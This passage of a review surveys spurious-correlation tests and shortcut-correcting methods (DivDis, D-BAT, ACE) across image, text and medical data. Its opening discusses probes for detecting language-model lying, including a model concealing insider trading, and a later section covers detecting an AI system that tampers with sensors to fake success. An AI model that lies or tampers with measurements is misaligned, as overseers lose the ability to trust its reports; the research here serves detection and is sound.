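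Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, added the word "banana" to a random half of the reviews and "shed" to the rest. The method requires a probe to give confident, opposite answers when a review is paired with "positive" and with "negative". A probe can do this by accepting "positive" whenever "banana" appears and "negative" whenever "shed" appears, regardless of what the review says. The method often learned this rule. When the researchers instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to learn her opinion.

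A probe trained with correct labels still worked, because a random word doesn't help predict those labels. The weakness is in the method's requirements, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the text can satisfy them.

The labels used to train deception probes often come from instructions. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to be honest or dishonest about simple facts and trained a probe on it. In such training data, dishonesty always coincides with an instruction to be dishonest. They also tested the probe in other situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading without having been told to lie. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. A probe that detected only the instruction would have failed on the insider trading test, so this is good evidence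 against that shortcut. The researchers still judged the probe too weak to be a robust defence.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a broader test from the same year, gave less encouraging results. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four open models, and varies why the model lies and what the lie is about so that a detector can't rely on the features of one kind of lie. The three detection methods tested consistently missed some kinds, especially lies that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone. Detectors that respond to suspicious-looking text would be expected to miss these, but the methods could also fail because the models represent different kinds of lies differently. Lying was also among the weakest of the 37 text features in the August 2026 contests, so a classifier trained to detect it has a good chance of following a cue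 that accompanies it in training instead.

Conflict cells are harder to fill for deception than for smiles or legs. The tester needs lies without the usual signs of lying and honest answers with those signs, and has to know which are which. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake or part of a role the model is playing, and researchers often can't tell which from the wording alone.

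## Does a good score on one reversed test carry over to other cues and to real use?

A high score on a reversed test shows that a classifier can label one set of examples correctly without relying on one cue. People who use these scores usually want to know more, such as whether the classifier also ignores untested cues and whether it will work on next year's patients. The score can be misleading even about the tested cue if researchers used reversed data to choose the classifier.

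### Choosing settings with reversed data

Researchers usually train networks with several settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the network that does best on a validation set. If that set contains conflict examples, this choice favours classifiers that ignore the cue, even though no network trains on those examples.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They compared nine training methods on seven image collections. Each collection has several *domains*, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the researchers hid one domain at a time for testing. They tried 20 random settings per method and picked the best in three different ways. For Colored MNIST, the red and green digits, the average accuracies were:

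| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method, along with the dataset. IRM beats ordinary training by 11.7 points if researchers choose settings using images like those in the test set, but trails it by 0.2 points if they use images like those in the training set.

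The effect on the reversed domain is larger than these averages suggest. Colour usually matches the label in two of the three domains and usually conflicts with it in the third, the reversed domain. When one of the first two is hidden, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour is nearly useless overall and the network has to learn shapes. Colour helps in training only when the reversed domain is hidden. A network that used shape in the first two cases and colour in the last would score about 75%, 75% and 10%, for an average of 53%, close to the observed 52.0%.

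Assuming both methods stay at about 73% accuracy in the two easier cases, choosing settings on test-like images raised accuracy on the reversed domain from about 10% to 30% for ordinary training and from about 9% to 65% for IRM.

Adding reversed data to the training set has a similar effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the median when colour usually matched the label in the new domain, but came close to the median when colour usually conflicted with the label.

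Choosing settings this way can be reasonable in practice. A hospital about to use a classifier may have some labelled conflict examples, and it would be foolish not to use them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this way of choosing settings valid for benchmarks, but they accept such results as a stopgap if researchers disclose what they did and limit their access to the test data. They limited themselves to 20 tries and didn't use test results to decide when to stop training. IRM's 70.2% is then a fair estimate of how well it can do when reversed examples are available for choosing settings, but little guide to how well it does without them.

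A few conflict examples may also be too few for choosing a correction method's settings. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods for correcting classifiers that follow a cue. Earlier papers often had plenty of conflict examples for validation, which Delzer and Bender think overstates how well the methods would work in practice. They therefore used small training and validation sets with labels strongly correlated with the cue, as is common in medical data, and found that choosing settings became unreliable.

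Suppose a validation set of 500 images has 5 conflict examples, and two settings have true conflict accuracies of 60% and 80%. A team that picks the setting with the higher measured conflict accuracy, breaking ties at random, will choose the worse one about a quarter of the time. With 100 conflict examples, it would almost never do so.

Four of the five methods also need to know which cell of the grid each example belongs to. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true cells and once with cells inferred by a program that groups images by the parts that influenced the network. The program did poorly with complicated features and very small cells. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which did best most consistently, adds edited images to the training data and doesn't need the cells. Bender helped develop it, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be useful.

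Pretraining can also give a network information about the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from weights that carry less of this information and testing every trained model on several domains.

### Two cues at once

Most of the tests described so far reverse a single cue, but photographs usually contain many. In 2023 Zhiheng Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two together. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears on a city or country background, next to a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, each cue matches the car 95% of the time, so both match in about 90% of images and both conflict in 0.25%. An ordinary network's accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 15 points when one cue conflicted with the car, and by about 70 when both did.

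A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network adds up its evidence and is right when the total is positive. The car always adds 1. Each cue adds 0.8 if it matches the car and subtracts 0.8 if it conflicts. Now suppose that a correction method removes the network's reliance on the background, and that the network comes to rely more on the second object, with a weight of 1.2:

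| | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| After correction | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Before the correction, the network passed both single-cue tests because either cue could make up for the other. Afterwards, it did better on the background test but failed when only the object was reversed. Li and colleagues found this pattern, which they compared to a game of Whac-A-Mole, in several real correction methods that reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on another.

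The second test, ImageNet-W, uses a cue discovered in ImageNet itself, where many photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar faint watermark to photographs of other things lowered the accuracy of nearly every model tested. A test of backgrounds or textures would not have revealed this.

Training methods sometimes work on more than one cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested IRM on three text datasets, each with three kinds of spurious correlation. When the correlation was reversed, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training set, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Because each case has its own training data, these results are evidence about the method. They don't show that a classifier trained to ignore one cue will ignore the others.

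*Escaping the SpuriVerse* gives better evidence of transfer between cues. Fine-tuning on some spurious patterns improved performance on patterns the model had not seen, although the model may only have learned to avoid the obvious answer.

A test builder who knows of two cues should reverse each one separately and then both together. This takes eight cells instead of four, and each further cue doubles the number. Nobody can fill the cells for every cue in a photograph, so even a thorough test covers only a few cues.

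### Benchmarks that don't reverse the cue

Many widely used benchmarks test classifiers on data from a new hospital, camera or country without checking whether any cue's relationship to the label has changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on such data and found that those more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on the new data too, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. The pattern held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across different network designs and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals.

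Researchers have often taken this pattern to mean that spurious cues seldom matter in practice. If the cues did matter, the models that used them most would do better on familiar data and worse on new data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reply in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks can't detect the problem, because nothing that changes in the new data would lower the accuracy of a model that uses a cue. In a workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, some of the same researchers state that for a test to be valid, the cue's correlation with the label must reverse in the new data, or the cue must become much weaker relative to noise.

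An invented example shows how large the change may need to be. One classifier uses only the core feature and is right 85% of the time on every kind of example. Another also uses a cue, and is right on 95% of aligned examples and 60% of conflict examples. At a mix rate of r, the second classifier's accuracy is 95 − 35r, in percentage points:

| Mix rate | Core feature only | Core feature and cue |
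|---|---|---|
| 5% (training) | 85% | 93.3% |
| 20% | 85% | 88% |
| 28.6% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 60% |

A benchmark with a mix rate of 20% has four times as many conflict examples as the training data, but the cue-user still ranks first on it. In this example, the ranking changes at a mix rate of 28.6%, where the cue is still right more often than wrong. So a benchmark can be valid without fully reversing the cue, but a modest increase in conflict examples may not be enough.

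When Salaudeen and colleagues checked the leading benchmarks, most still showed accuracy on the line. They suggest looking for data from natural upheavals such as a pandemic, which can change how a cue relates to the label. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article on this work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, adds that averaging results over several datasets can hide the informative ones.

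The absence of accuracy on the line doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid, however. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can together produce a negative correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. The correlation also depends on which models are tested, since a more varied set can show a weak or negative correlation on datasets where a narrow set shows a strong positive one.

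A benchmark that appears harmless may still contain a large group of examples on which models that do better on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in seven benchmarks. For one, they trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. The researchers then used a program to search for a subset of the new X-rays with the lowest possible correlation. It found a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. The other 16,433 X-rays must therefore account for the positive trend in the full set.

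A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers added several checks. They measured the final correlations on models not used in the search. The result also held when those models came from different design families, though the correlation changed in strength. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The images misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so the selected subset was not just a collection of difficult images. However, the researchers tested the new models on the same X-rays, and using new X-rays as well would have been a stronger check. The subset differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how many X-rays showed support devices, but these differences don't identify the cue that misled the models.

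A subset with a clear negative correlation could include about half the examples in a set of online comments, but only 6% of those in a set of drawings and photographs. Vision-language models that had not been trained on the benchmarks showed positive correlations of at least 0.62 even on the selected images. The researchers don't take this as evidence of robustness, because these models may have seen all of the data before or none of it.

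Some researchers would say that a correlation that helps across the whole population isn't spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that it still harms the people for whom it fails, and that an average doesn't show this harm. Both positions can be right about the same X-ray classifier, because a hospital may care about both the classifier's overall error rate and which patients the errors affect.

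Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise similar doubts about text models in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* They challenge the assumption that testing a question-answering model on a different dataset will reveal its failures, and compare the results of such tests with shortcuts that researchers have already documented in the models.

### Are real conflicts rarer or milder?

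How much low accuracy on conflict examples matters in practice depends on how often they occur in real use. A classifier that gets every aligned example right but only 10% of conflict examples loses less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy if one real case in 200 is a conflict, and 18 points if one in five is. A reversed test doesn't measure how common conflicts are, so someone has to count them in the real data.

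This calculation also assumes that real conflict examples are as misleading as those in the test. They may not be, since a pasted background or an extra leg looks strange. Tests made from ordinary photographs avoid this problem. For CounterAnimal (2024), Qizhou Wang and colleagues sorted photographs of animals by background and compared, for example, polar bears on snow with polar bears on grass. For each animal, they kept two backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed sharply. CLIP models with other designs and training data also did worse on the unusual backgrounds, but networks trained on ImageNet were affected much less.

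CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models follow some natural backgrounds, but poor evidence about whether they do so more than ImageNet networks do. Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that had misled one CLIP model. That model's chance errors would not explain why so many other CLIP models failed on the same photographs, but the selection did bias the comparison with ImageNet networks against CLIP. Choosing the backgrounds with an ImageNet network might have given the opposite result. Wang and colleagues had made the same criticism of earlier tests, which other researchers had built around the failures of ImageNet networks and on which CLIP looked impressively robust.

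Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested ImageNet networks on web photographs that showed a cue without the object. They used one network's internal features to suggest possible cues, and people checked the suggestions, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. This produced 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One was the bird feeder, which is clearly visible in only about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds. Four ImageNet models labelled pictures of feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present, including some with bees on the feeder.

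So real photographs can trigger the failure, and a cue can be harmful even if most training examples of the class lack it. But Neuhaus and colleagues searched for these photographs, so their test doesn't show how often a user would come across one.

That frequency depends on where people will use the classifier. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a correlation may hold in another city but fail on another continent. If a classifier had to work under every possible change, every correlation would count as spurious, because each one fails under some change. A builder therefore has to say which changes are likely before anyone can judge whether a test is too harsh.

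### Medical images

Doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain. X-rays labelled as pneumothorax therefore often show a drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would then be best at finding patients who are already being treated.

In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this on a public set of X-rays. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test data had a drain. The network's AUROC was about 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. These were real patients, and a correct answer matters most for the untreated ones. Part of the gap may arise because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and small ones are harder to see.

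Nearly complete correlations also arise by accident. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams took their positive X-rays from one set of hospitals and their negative ones from another. Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks trained on such data did very well on held-out images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks responded to text markers and image edges as well as to the lungs. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that similarly relied on markers that differed between hospitals with different rates of pneumonia.

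Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, created such correlations deliberately, using real breast MRI scans from a collection of over 900 patients. The task was to tell image slices with a tumour from slices without one. For each cue, they selected or altered the training and validation images so that the cue always matched the label. They then tested the network on other patients, without that correlation. The results for a ResNet-50 were:

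| Cue that matched the label in training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Scanner's magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Image upright or upside down | 100% | 52% |

All five cues correlated perfectly with the label, yet the damage ranged from slight to total. A team that had tested only ethnicity might have thought the network fairly safe. The amount of training data varied somewhat, so the small differences between the first three cues mean little, but the last two differ clearly from them. Won and colleagues repeated the experiments on those two cues ten times with different patients and got similar results.

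Because the test data did not reverse the cue, a network could score near 50% either by guessing or by following the cue. For field strength, the network's answers show that it followed the cue, because it labelled all scans from the weaker (1.5-tesla) machines as tumours and all scans from the stronger (3-tesla) ones as tumour-free. On a fully reversed test, it would have scored close to 0%.

For the upside-down images, the published figures suggest that the network correctly classified about 4% of the tumour slices and all of the tumour-free ones. The paper calls these figures predictive values, but in the test results they average to the overall accuracy, as the accuracies for two equally large classes would. The test images were probably all the same way up, so the network labelled nearly all of them tumour-free.

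Nobody can tell the two scanner strengths apart by looking at the images. Won and colleagues could test this cue because the hospital had recorded it, along with more than 100 other features. Many datasets lack such records, so a team has to rely on tools that search for cues inside the model.

Those tools can be misled too. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a reversed test for them. In 400 training examples, feature A appears in every positive example and no negative one, while feature B appears in 10% of positives and 90% of negatives. In the test data, B goes with the positive label instead. A model trained on these examples should ignore B or count it against a positive answer. A tool that only checks which features accompany the model's positive answers in the test data could wrongly report that B causes those answers.

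### What a pass or a fail justifies

If a classifier passes a reversed test and the controls, and nobody used reversed data to train or choose it, a team can conclude that this cue doesn't decide its answers on examples like those tested. Where the cue is a known danger, that is a good reason to prefer the classifier to one that fails, but it doesn't show that the classifier is robust to shortcuts in general. A hospital worried about chest drains should still collect X-rays of its own untreated patients, and it can't infer from a pass on drains whether the classifier relies on differences between scanners.

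A fail supports a firmer conclusion than a pass, because one well-controlled failure is enough to show that the classifier relies on the cue. If the conflict cases include patients who need a diagnosis, a failure can justify keeping the classifier out of use until someone fixes the problem. It doesn't give the error rate to expect in practice, which also depends on how common those patients are. It also doesn't show that the network can't recognise the core feature, which the core-alone control tests.

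## What if nothing in the training data says which cue was intended?

If every smiling face in the training data has the word HAPPY on it and every unsmiling face has the word SAD, the labels can't show whether the team meant the classifier to use the expression or the word. People need information from outside the data to call reliance on either one an error.

### Is following the word a mistake?

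In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) call such data *underspecified*, arguing that the labelled examples give a learner too little reason to prefer any one of the rules that fit them. On this view, a classifier that labels a smiling face marked SAD as "sad" has made no mistake, because its examples allowed both rules. Aligned AI points out that "happy" would be just as wrong if the team wanted the classifier to read the text.

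People train classifiers for a purpose, and that purpose determines which cue was intended. A network that detects chest drains is no use for finding untreated patients, however well the drains matched the training labels.

Both positions are right, because one is about the finished classifier and the other is about the training procedure. A reversed test measures whether the classifier is fit for its intended purpose. But a failure doesn't show that the training procedure was at fault, since the purpose couldn't be inferred from those labels alone. If a network passes the smile test after training on a complete correlation, its design or pretraining biased it toward the cue the team happened to want. A team that wanted the word instead would have got a failing classifier from the same network and training images.

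Even if neither answer is wrong, one can object to a confident answer. Lee and colleagues appeal to the maximum entropy principle, under which a reasoner without complete knowledge should spread belief over all the possibilities that fit. If a classifier gives "sad" a probability of 99% on a conflict photograph, its confidence doesn't reflect the other rule, which fits the evidence equally well. Aligned AI wants a program to find both rules and then ask a person which one was meant.

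### The HappyFaces challenge

Aligned AI's HappyFaces challenge tests the first half of that plan. Entrants must use the labelled aligned images and the unlabelled mixed ones to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without being told which cell an unlabelled image comes from. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on images drawn equally from the four cells.

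Suppose both classifiers read the word. The one meant for words is always right. The one meant for expressions is right on the aligned half of the images and wrong on the conflict half, so it scores 50%, and the pair averages 75%. Two classifiers that both read the face get the same average. So does any pair that labels the aligned images correctly and always gives identical answers, because the two correct answers differ on a conflict image and identical answers get exactly one of them right.

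Aligned AI gives a different explanation, also correct, that an algorithm can reach 0.75 "by mostly random behaviour". Two classifiers that label the aligned images correctly and guess at random on the others score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 each, whereas guessing on every image would score only 0.5. On either explanation, classifiers can reach 0.75 using only what they learn from the labelled images. If a pair gets every aligned image right, a score of s means an average accuracy of 2s − 1 on the conflict images, so 0.9 corresponds to 80% and 0.925 to 85%.

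The benchmark has two targets: the lowest mix rate in the unlabelled images at which both classifiers exceed 90%, and average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. Lower rates are harder because there are fewer conflict images to learn from, and at 0% there are none. Aligned AI reported 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. The announcement gives 0.925 as a single figure. If that is the average of the two classifiers, it could mean 100% on words and 85% on expressions, which would miss the first target. Aligned AI compared its methods with DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, which tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%.

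One commenter on the announcement thought this was a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and use the labelled images to recognise the two aligned ones. It could then build two classifiers, one labelling the remaining groups "happy" and "sad" and the other swapping those labels. The commenter expected this simple version to lose because the sorting step ignores the labels, and suggested clustering methods that use them. Sorting would also fail if the images fell most obviously into other groups, such as men and women in bright and dim light.

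Aligned AI responded to the worry about cropping by asking entrants not to cheat by using what they know about the features. Another commenter accepted this for a benchmark but said that a company buying a safety product should want such knowledge built in. Aligned AI agreed that companies need engineers who know the domain. It described the challenge as a toy model of a tool that these engineers would add to a deployed system, to detect when features that usually occur together unexpectedly stop doing so. This is a reasonable defence, since an engineer who already knows about the printed word can collect examples where the cues conflict.

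A follow-up contest, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), used the same design with a different label. Entrants had to tell old faces from young ones. Each picture had the word "old" or "young" printed on it, and the word was always correct in the labelled set.

### Three ways to make classifiers disagree

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all train at least two classifiers to label the training images correctly, and add a penalty, calculated on unlabelled images, that is meant to push the classifiers towards different features. The formulas below are for two classifiers and two labels.

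DivDis uses one network with a separate output, or *head*, for each classifier. Its penalty is the mutual information between the heads' answers:

Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p₁(a) p₂(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images on which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, while p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the shares for each head separately. The sum runs over the four pairs of predictions and is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. An optional second penalty keeps each head's share of "happy" predictions near a chosen value. Without it, a head could become independent by giving every unlabelled image the same label.

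Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything while using the same feature.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do ask for disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one classifier in the ordinary way. It then trains another with this penalty on each unlabelled image:

−ln [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

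Now p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "happy". If each picked its answer at random with those probabilities, the expression in square brackets would be the chance that the answers differ. The penalty is near zero only when the classifiers confidently disagree. For a simplified case with two yes-or-no features, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if the first classifier uses one feature, the second will use only the other. The proof requires unlabelled data with the feature combinations that the training data lack.

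ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, asks for disagreement on only some of the images. The user sets a minimum mix rate. With 100 unlabelled images and a minimum of 10%, ACE selects the five images most likely to be "sad" to the first classifier and "happy" to the second, and the five most likely to be the reverse. It then trains the classifiers on these guesses as if they were true labels. For the first five images, the penalty is the average of

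−ln(1 − p₁) − ln p₂

and for the other five it is the same with the classifiers exchanged. ACE ignores the remaining 90 images and makes a new selection at every step of training. The hope is that two classifiers already disagree a little, mostly on real conflict images, and that training strengthens this disagreement. To avoid bad early guesses, the minimum starts at zero and rises gradually.

### Which mix rate does each method need?

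Take 100 unlabelled faces, half of them smiling and half marked HAPPY, with the two kinds of conflict equally common. One classifier reads the face and the other reads the word, and each gives its answer a probability of 99%. This is the pair we want, so its penalty should be as low as possible:

| Penalty for the right pair | 10 conflict images | 50 conflict images | 100 conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
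| DivDis | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The penalties have different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. When ten of the 100 images are conflict images, the DivDis penalty rewards the heads for disagreeing on 50 images. Forty of those must be aligned images, where disagreement means one head is wrong. D-BAT rewards disagreement on all 100, which requires a wrong answer on each of the 90 aligned images. ACE also rewards wrong answers on aligned images if its minimum is too high.

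Daniels and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Under D-BAT, the right pair reaches the lowest possible penalty only at a mix rate of 1. Under ACE, it does so only if the assumed minimum for each kind of conflict is no higher than the true rate. Under DivDis, the mix rate must be a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, where a is the share of faces that are smiling and b is the share marked HAPPY. This is 50% when both shares are 50%, and 18% when both are 90%.

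These conditions help to settle a dispute over whether to minimise mutual information, as DivDis does, or maximise disagreement, as D-BAT does. Pagliardini and colleagues, who developed D-BAT, call mutual information the wrong measure. In their example, labelled points lie in two diagonally opposite quarters of a square, so both a horizontal and a vertical line separate the classes. When they fixed the first classifier as the horizontal line, minimising mutual information gave a diagonal, while maximising disagreement gave the vertical line they wanted. But all of their unlabelled points lay in the other two quarters, where the horizontal and vertical rules always conflict, so the mix rate was 1, which is the case that suits D-BAT.

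*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed a similar square at several mix rates. It proved that D-BAT finds the vertical line at a mix rate of 1, and that a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after the other finds it at 0.5. The same pattern appeared in images that join a digit to a car or truck, where accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Changing the weight of the penalty didn't make up for the loss.

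### What the methods achieve

Despite these conditions, each method can do far better than ordinary training. Lee and colleagues removed every conflict image from the Waterbirds training set and gave DivDis unlabelled images from all four cells. The better head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two ordinarily trained classifiers scored 34.8% when combined, and the better of the two scored 36.0%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from training the heads to differ rather than from using labels to choose between them.

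On the digit-and-vehicle images, an ordinary network scored 50.0% and D-BAT's better classifier scored 73.3%. The digits in the unlabelled images were random, so D-BAT's assumption was false. D-BAT's penalty can still help because a small weight keeps it from outweighing the labelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights from one millionth to 1 across their experiments. When the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT scored 58.0%.

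Daniels and colleagues compared all three methods on six datasets with complete correlations. These were a set of points on a grid, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, and versions of Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and the MNLI sentence pairs without conflict examples. They varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 0.1 to 1 and measured accuracy on both features:

| Method | Where it did best | Elsewhere |
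|---|---|---|
| ACE, minimum 10% | ahead of all others at a mix rate of 0.1 | accuracy fell as the mix rate rose |
| ACE, minimum 50% | ahead of all others at 0.5 and above | poor below 0.5 |
| DivDis | 0.5 | worse on both sides |
| D-BAT | 1 | low median accuracy at every mix rate |

The fall for ACE with a 10% minimum can happen even though the right pair's penalty stays at 0.04 in the example above, because other pairs can also have a low penalty. If half the images are conflicts and ACE uses only a tenth of all images, many wrong pairs can satisfy it.

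D-BAT's low median probably has to do with its first step, which trains a classifier in the ordinary way. This classifier has to rely on one feature before a second classifier can be pushed towards the other. If the features are about equally simple, the first classifier may use both.

Daniels and colleagues also chose settings without labels for the mixed data, using the sum of the error on held-out labelled images and the penalty on held-out unlabelled ones. This sum predicted test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE but less reliably for DivDis and D-BAT, so the comparison may understate how well those two can do with better settings. Some of the researchers work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the study, and ACE has a patent pending. Benoit and colleagues independently found the same sensitivity in DivDis and D-BAT, but they didn't test ACE.

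The original Waterbirds data, with an incomplete correlation, gave these results:

| | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |

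The two averages for ordinary training have a mean of 73.9%, close to the 75% that a single rule gets when used for both features. ACE with a 50% minimum clearly learned the background better than DivDis, but its lead of 3.2 points in the worst group is small compared with the variation between runs. A team that only wants a bird classifier therefore has little reason here to prefer ACE.

The researchers repeated the test with background labels for the second classifier, which removed most of the ambiguity. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. Its first classifier presumably learned a cleaner rule, which gave the second a better target to disagree with.

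### Detecting tampered measurements

Complete correlations also arise when people judge an AI system by measurements that the system could alter. Suppose several sensors indicate whether a diamond is still in its vault. In a trusted set of cases, the sensors are always right, so "the diamond is safe" and "all the sensors indicate that it is safe" fit the labels equally well. In harder, untrusted cases, the system may have tampered with the sensors. *Measurement tampering detection* is the task of telling real successes from faked ones in these untrusted cases.

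Daniels and colleagues tried ACE and DivDis on two such datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, using small language models. Tampering never occurs when the outcome is really good, so the only possible conflict is a bad outcome with good measurements. They therefore had ACE look only for this conflict. About 10% of the untrusted cases were fake successes, which matched the 10% minimum they gave ACE.

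A probe trained to recognise untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other did best on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories it did worse than the probe but much better than two simple baselines, one trained only on trusted cases and one that predicted whether all the measurements would be good. DivDis beat the baselines but did worse than ACE.

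The probe needs examples where the system tampered with some sensors but missed others. ACE treats the untrusted cases as unlabelled and doesn't use the individual measurements, so it might still work against a system that never misses a sensor. The researchers suggest this but didn't test it.

### Disagreeing about the wrong thing

Two classifiers can satisfy any of these penalties without learning the two features that people care about. Suppose the unlabelled faces come from a different camera. One classifier could learn to read the word but give the opposite answer if the picture comes from the new camera. It would label every training image correctly and disagree on every unlabelled image with a classifier that simply reads the word. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails in this way when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another feature. They found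 that larger networks, which can more easily learn such rules, needed a smaller penalty.

Training more classifiers doesn't guarantee that one of them will be accurate either. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n unlabelled images there can be 2n − 1 classifiers, any two of which agree on at most half the images, and none of which gets more than half of them right. With four images, for example, there can be seven such classifiers, all no better than chance. In practice, going from two heads to five didn't help DivDis on the fully correlated Waterbirds. With one pretrained network, its worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

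So the methods depend on the right rule being one of the first they find, which in turn depends on which rules the network learns most readily. Benoit and colleagues showed how easily this can fail by running D-BAT with two kinds of network, a simple one and a ResNet-18, keeping the training images fixed and changing only the unlabelled ones. When the shortcut that the simple network learns most readily was always wrong in the unlabelled images, the simple network scored 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%. When the shortcut that the ResNet learns most readily was always wrong instead, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

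ACE users also have to guess the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimum rates and watching the loss on held-out data, which should stay fairly flat until the minimum exceeds the true rate and then rise. This signal was very strong on artificial images and moderately strong on realistic ones. But they used the true mix rates and test results to set the cut-off for "too high", so a team without that information can't be sure the same cut-off will work.

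### Someone still has to choose

A team can leave the intended cue undecided and treat disagreement among classifiers as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four classifiers on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, then averaged each group's answers on pictures of things outside those classes. Ordinary groups often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT groups mostly stayed below 0.7. The D-BAT groups lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on pictures from the five training classes.

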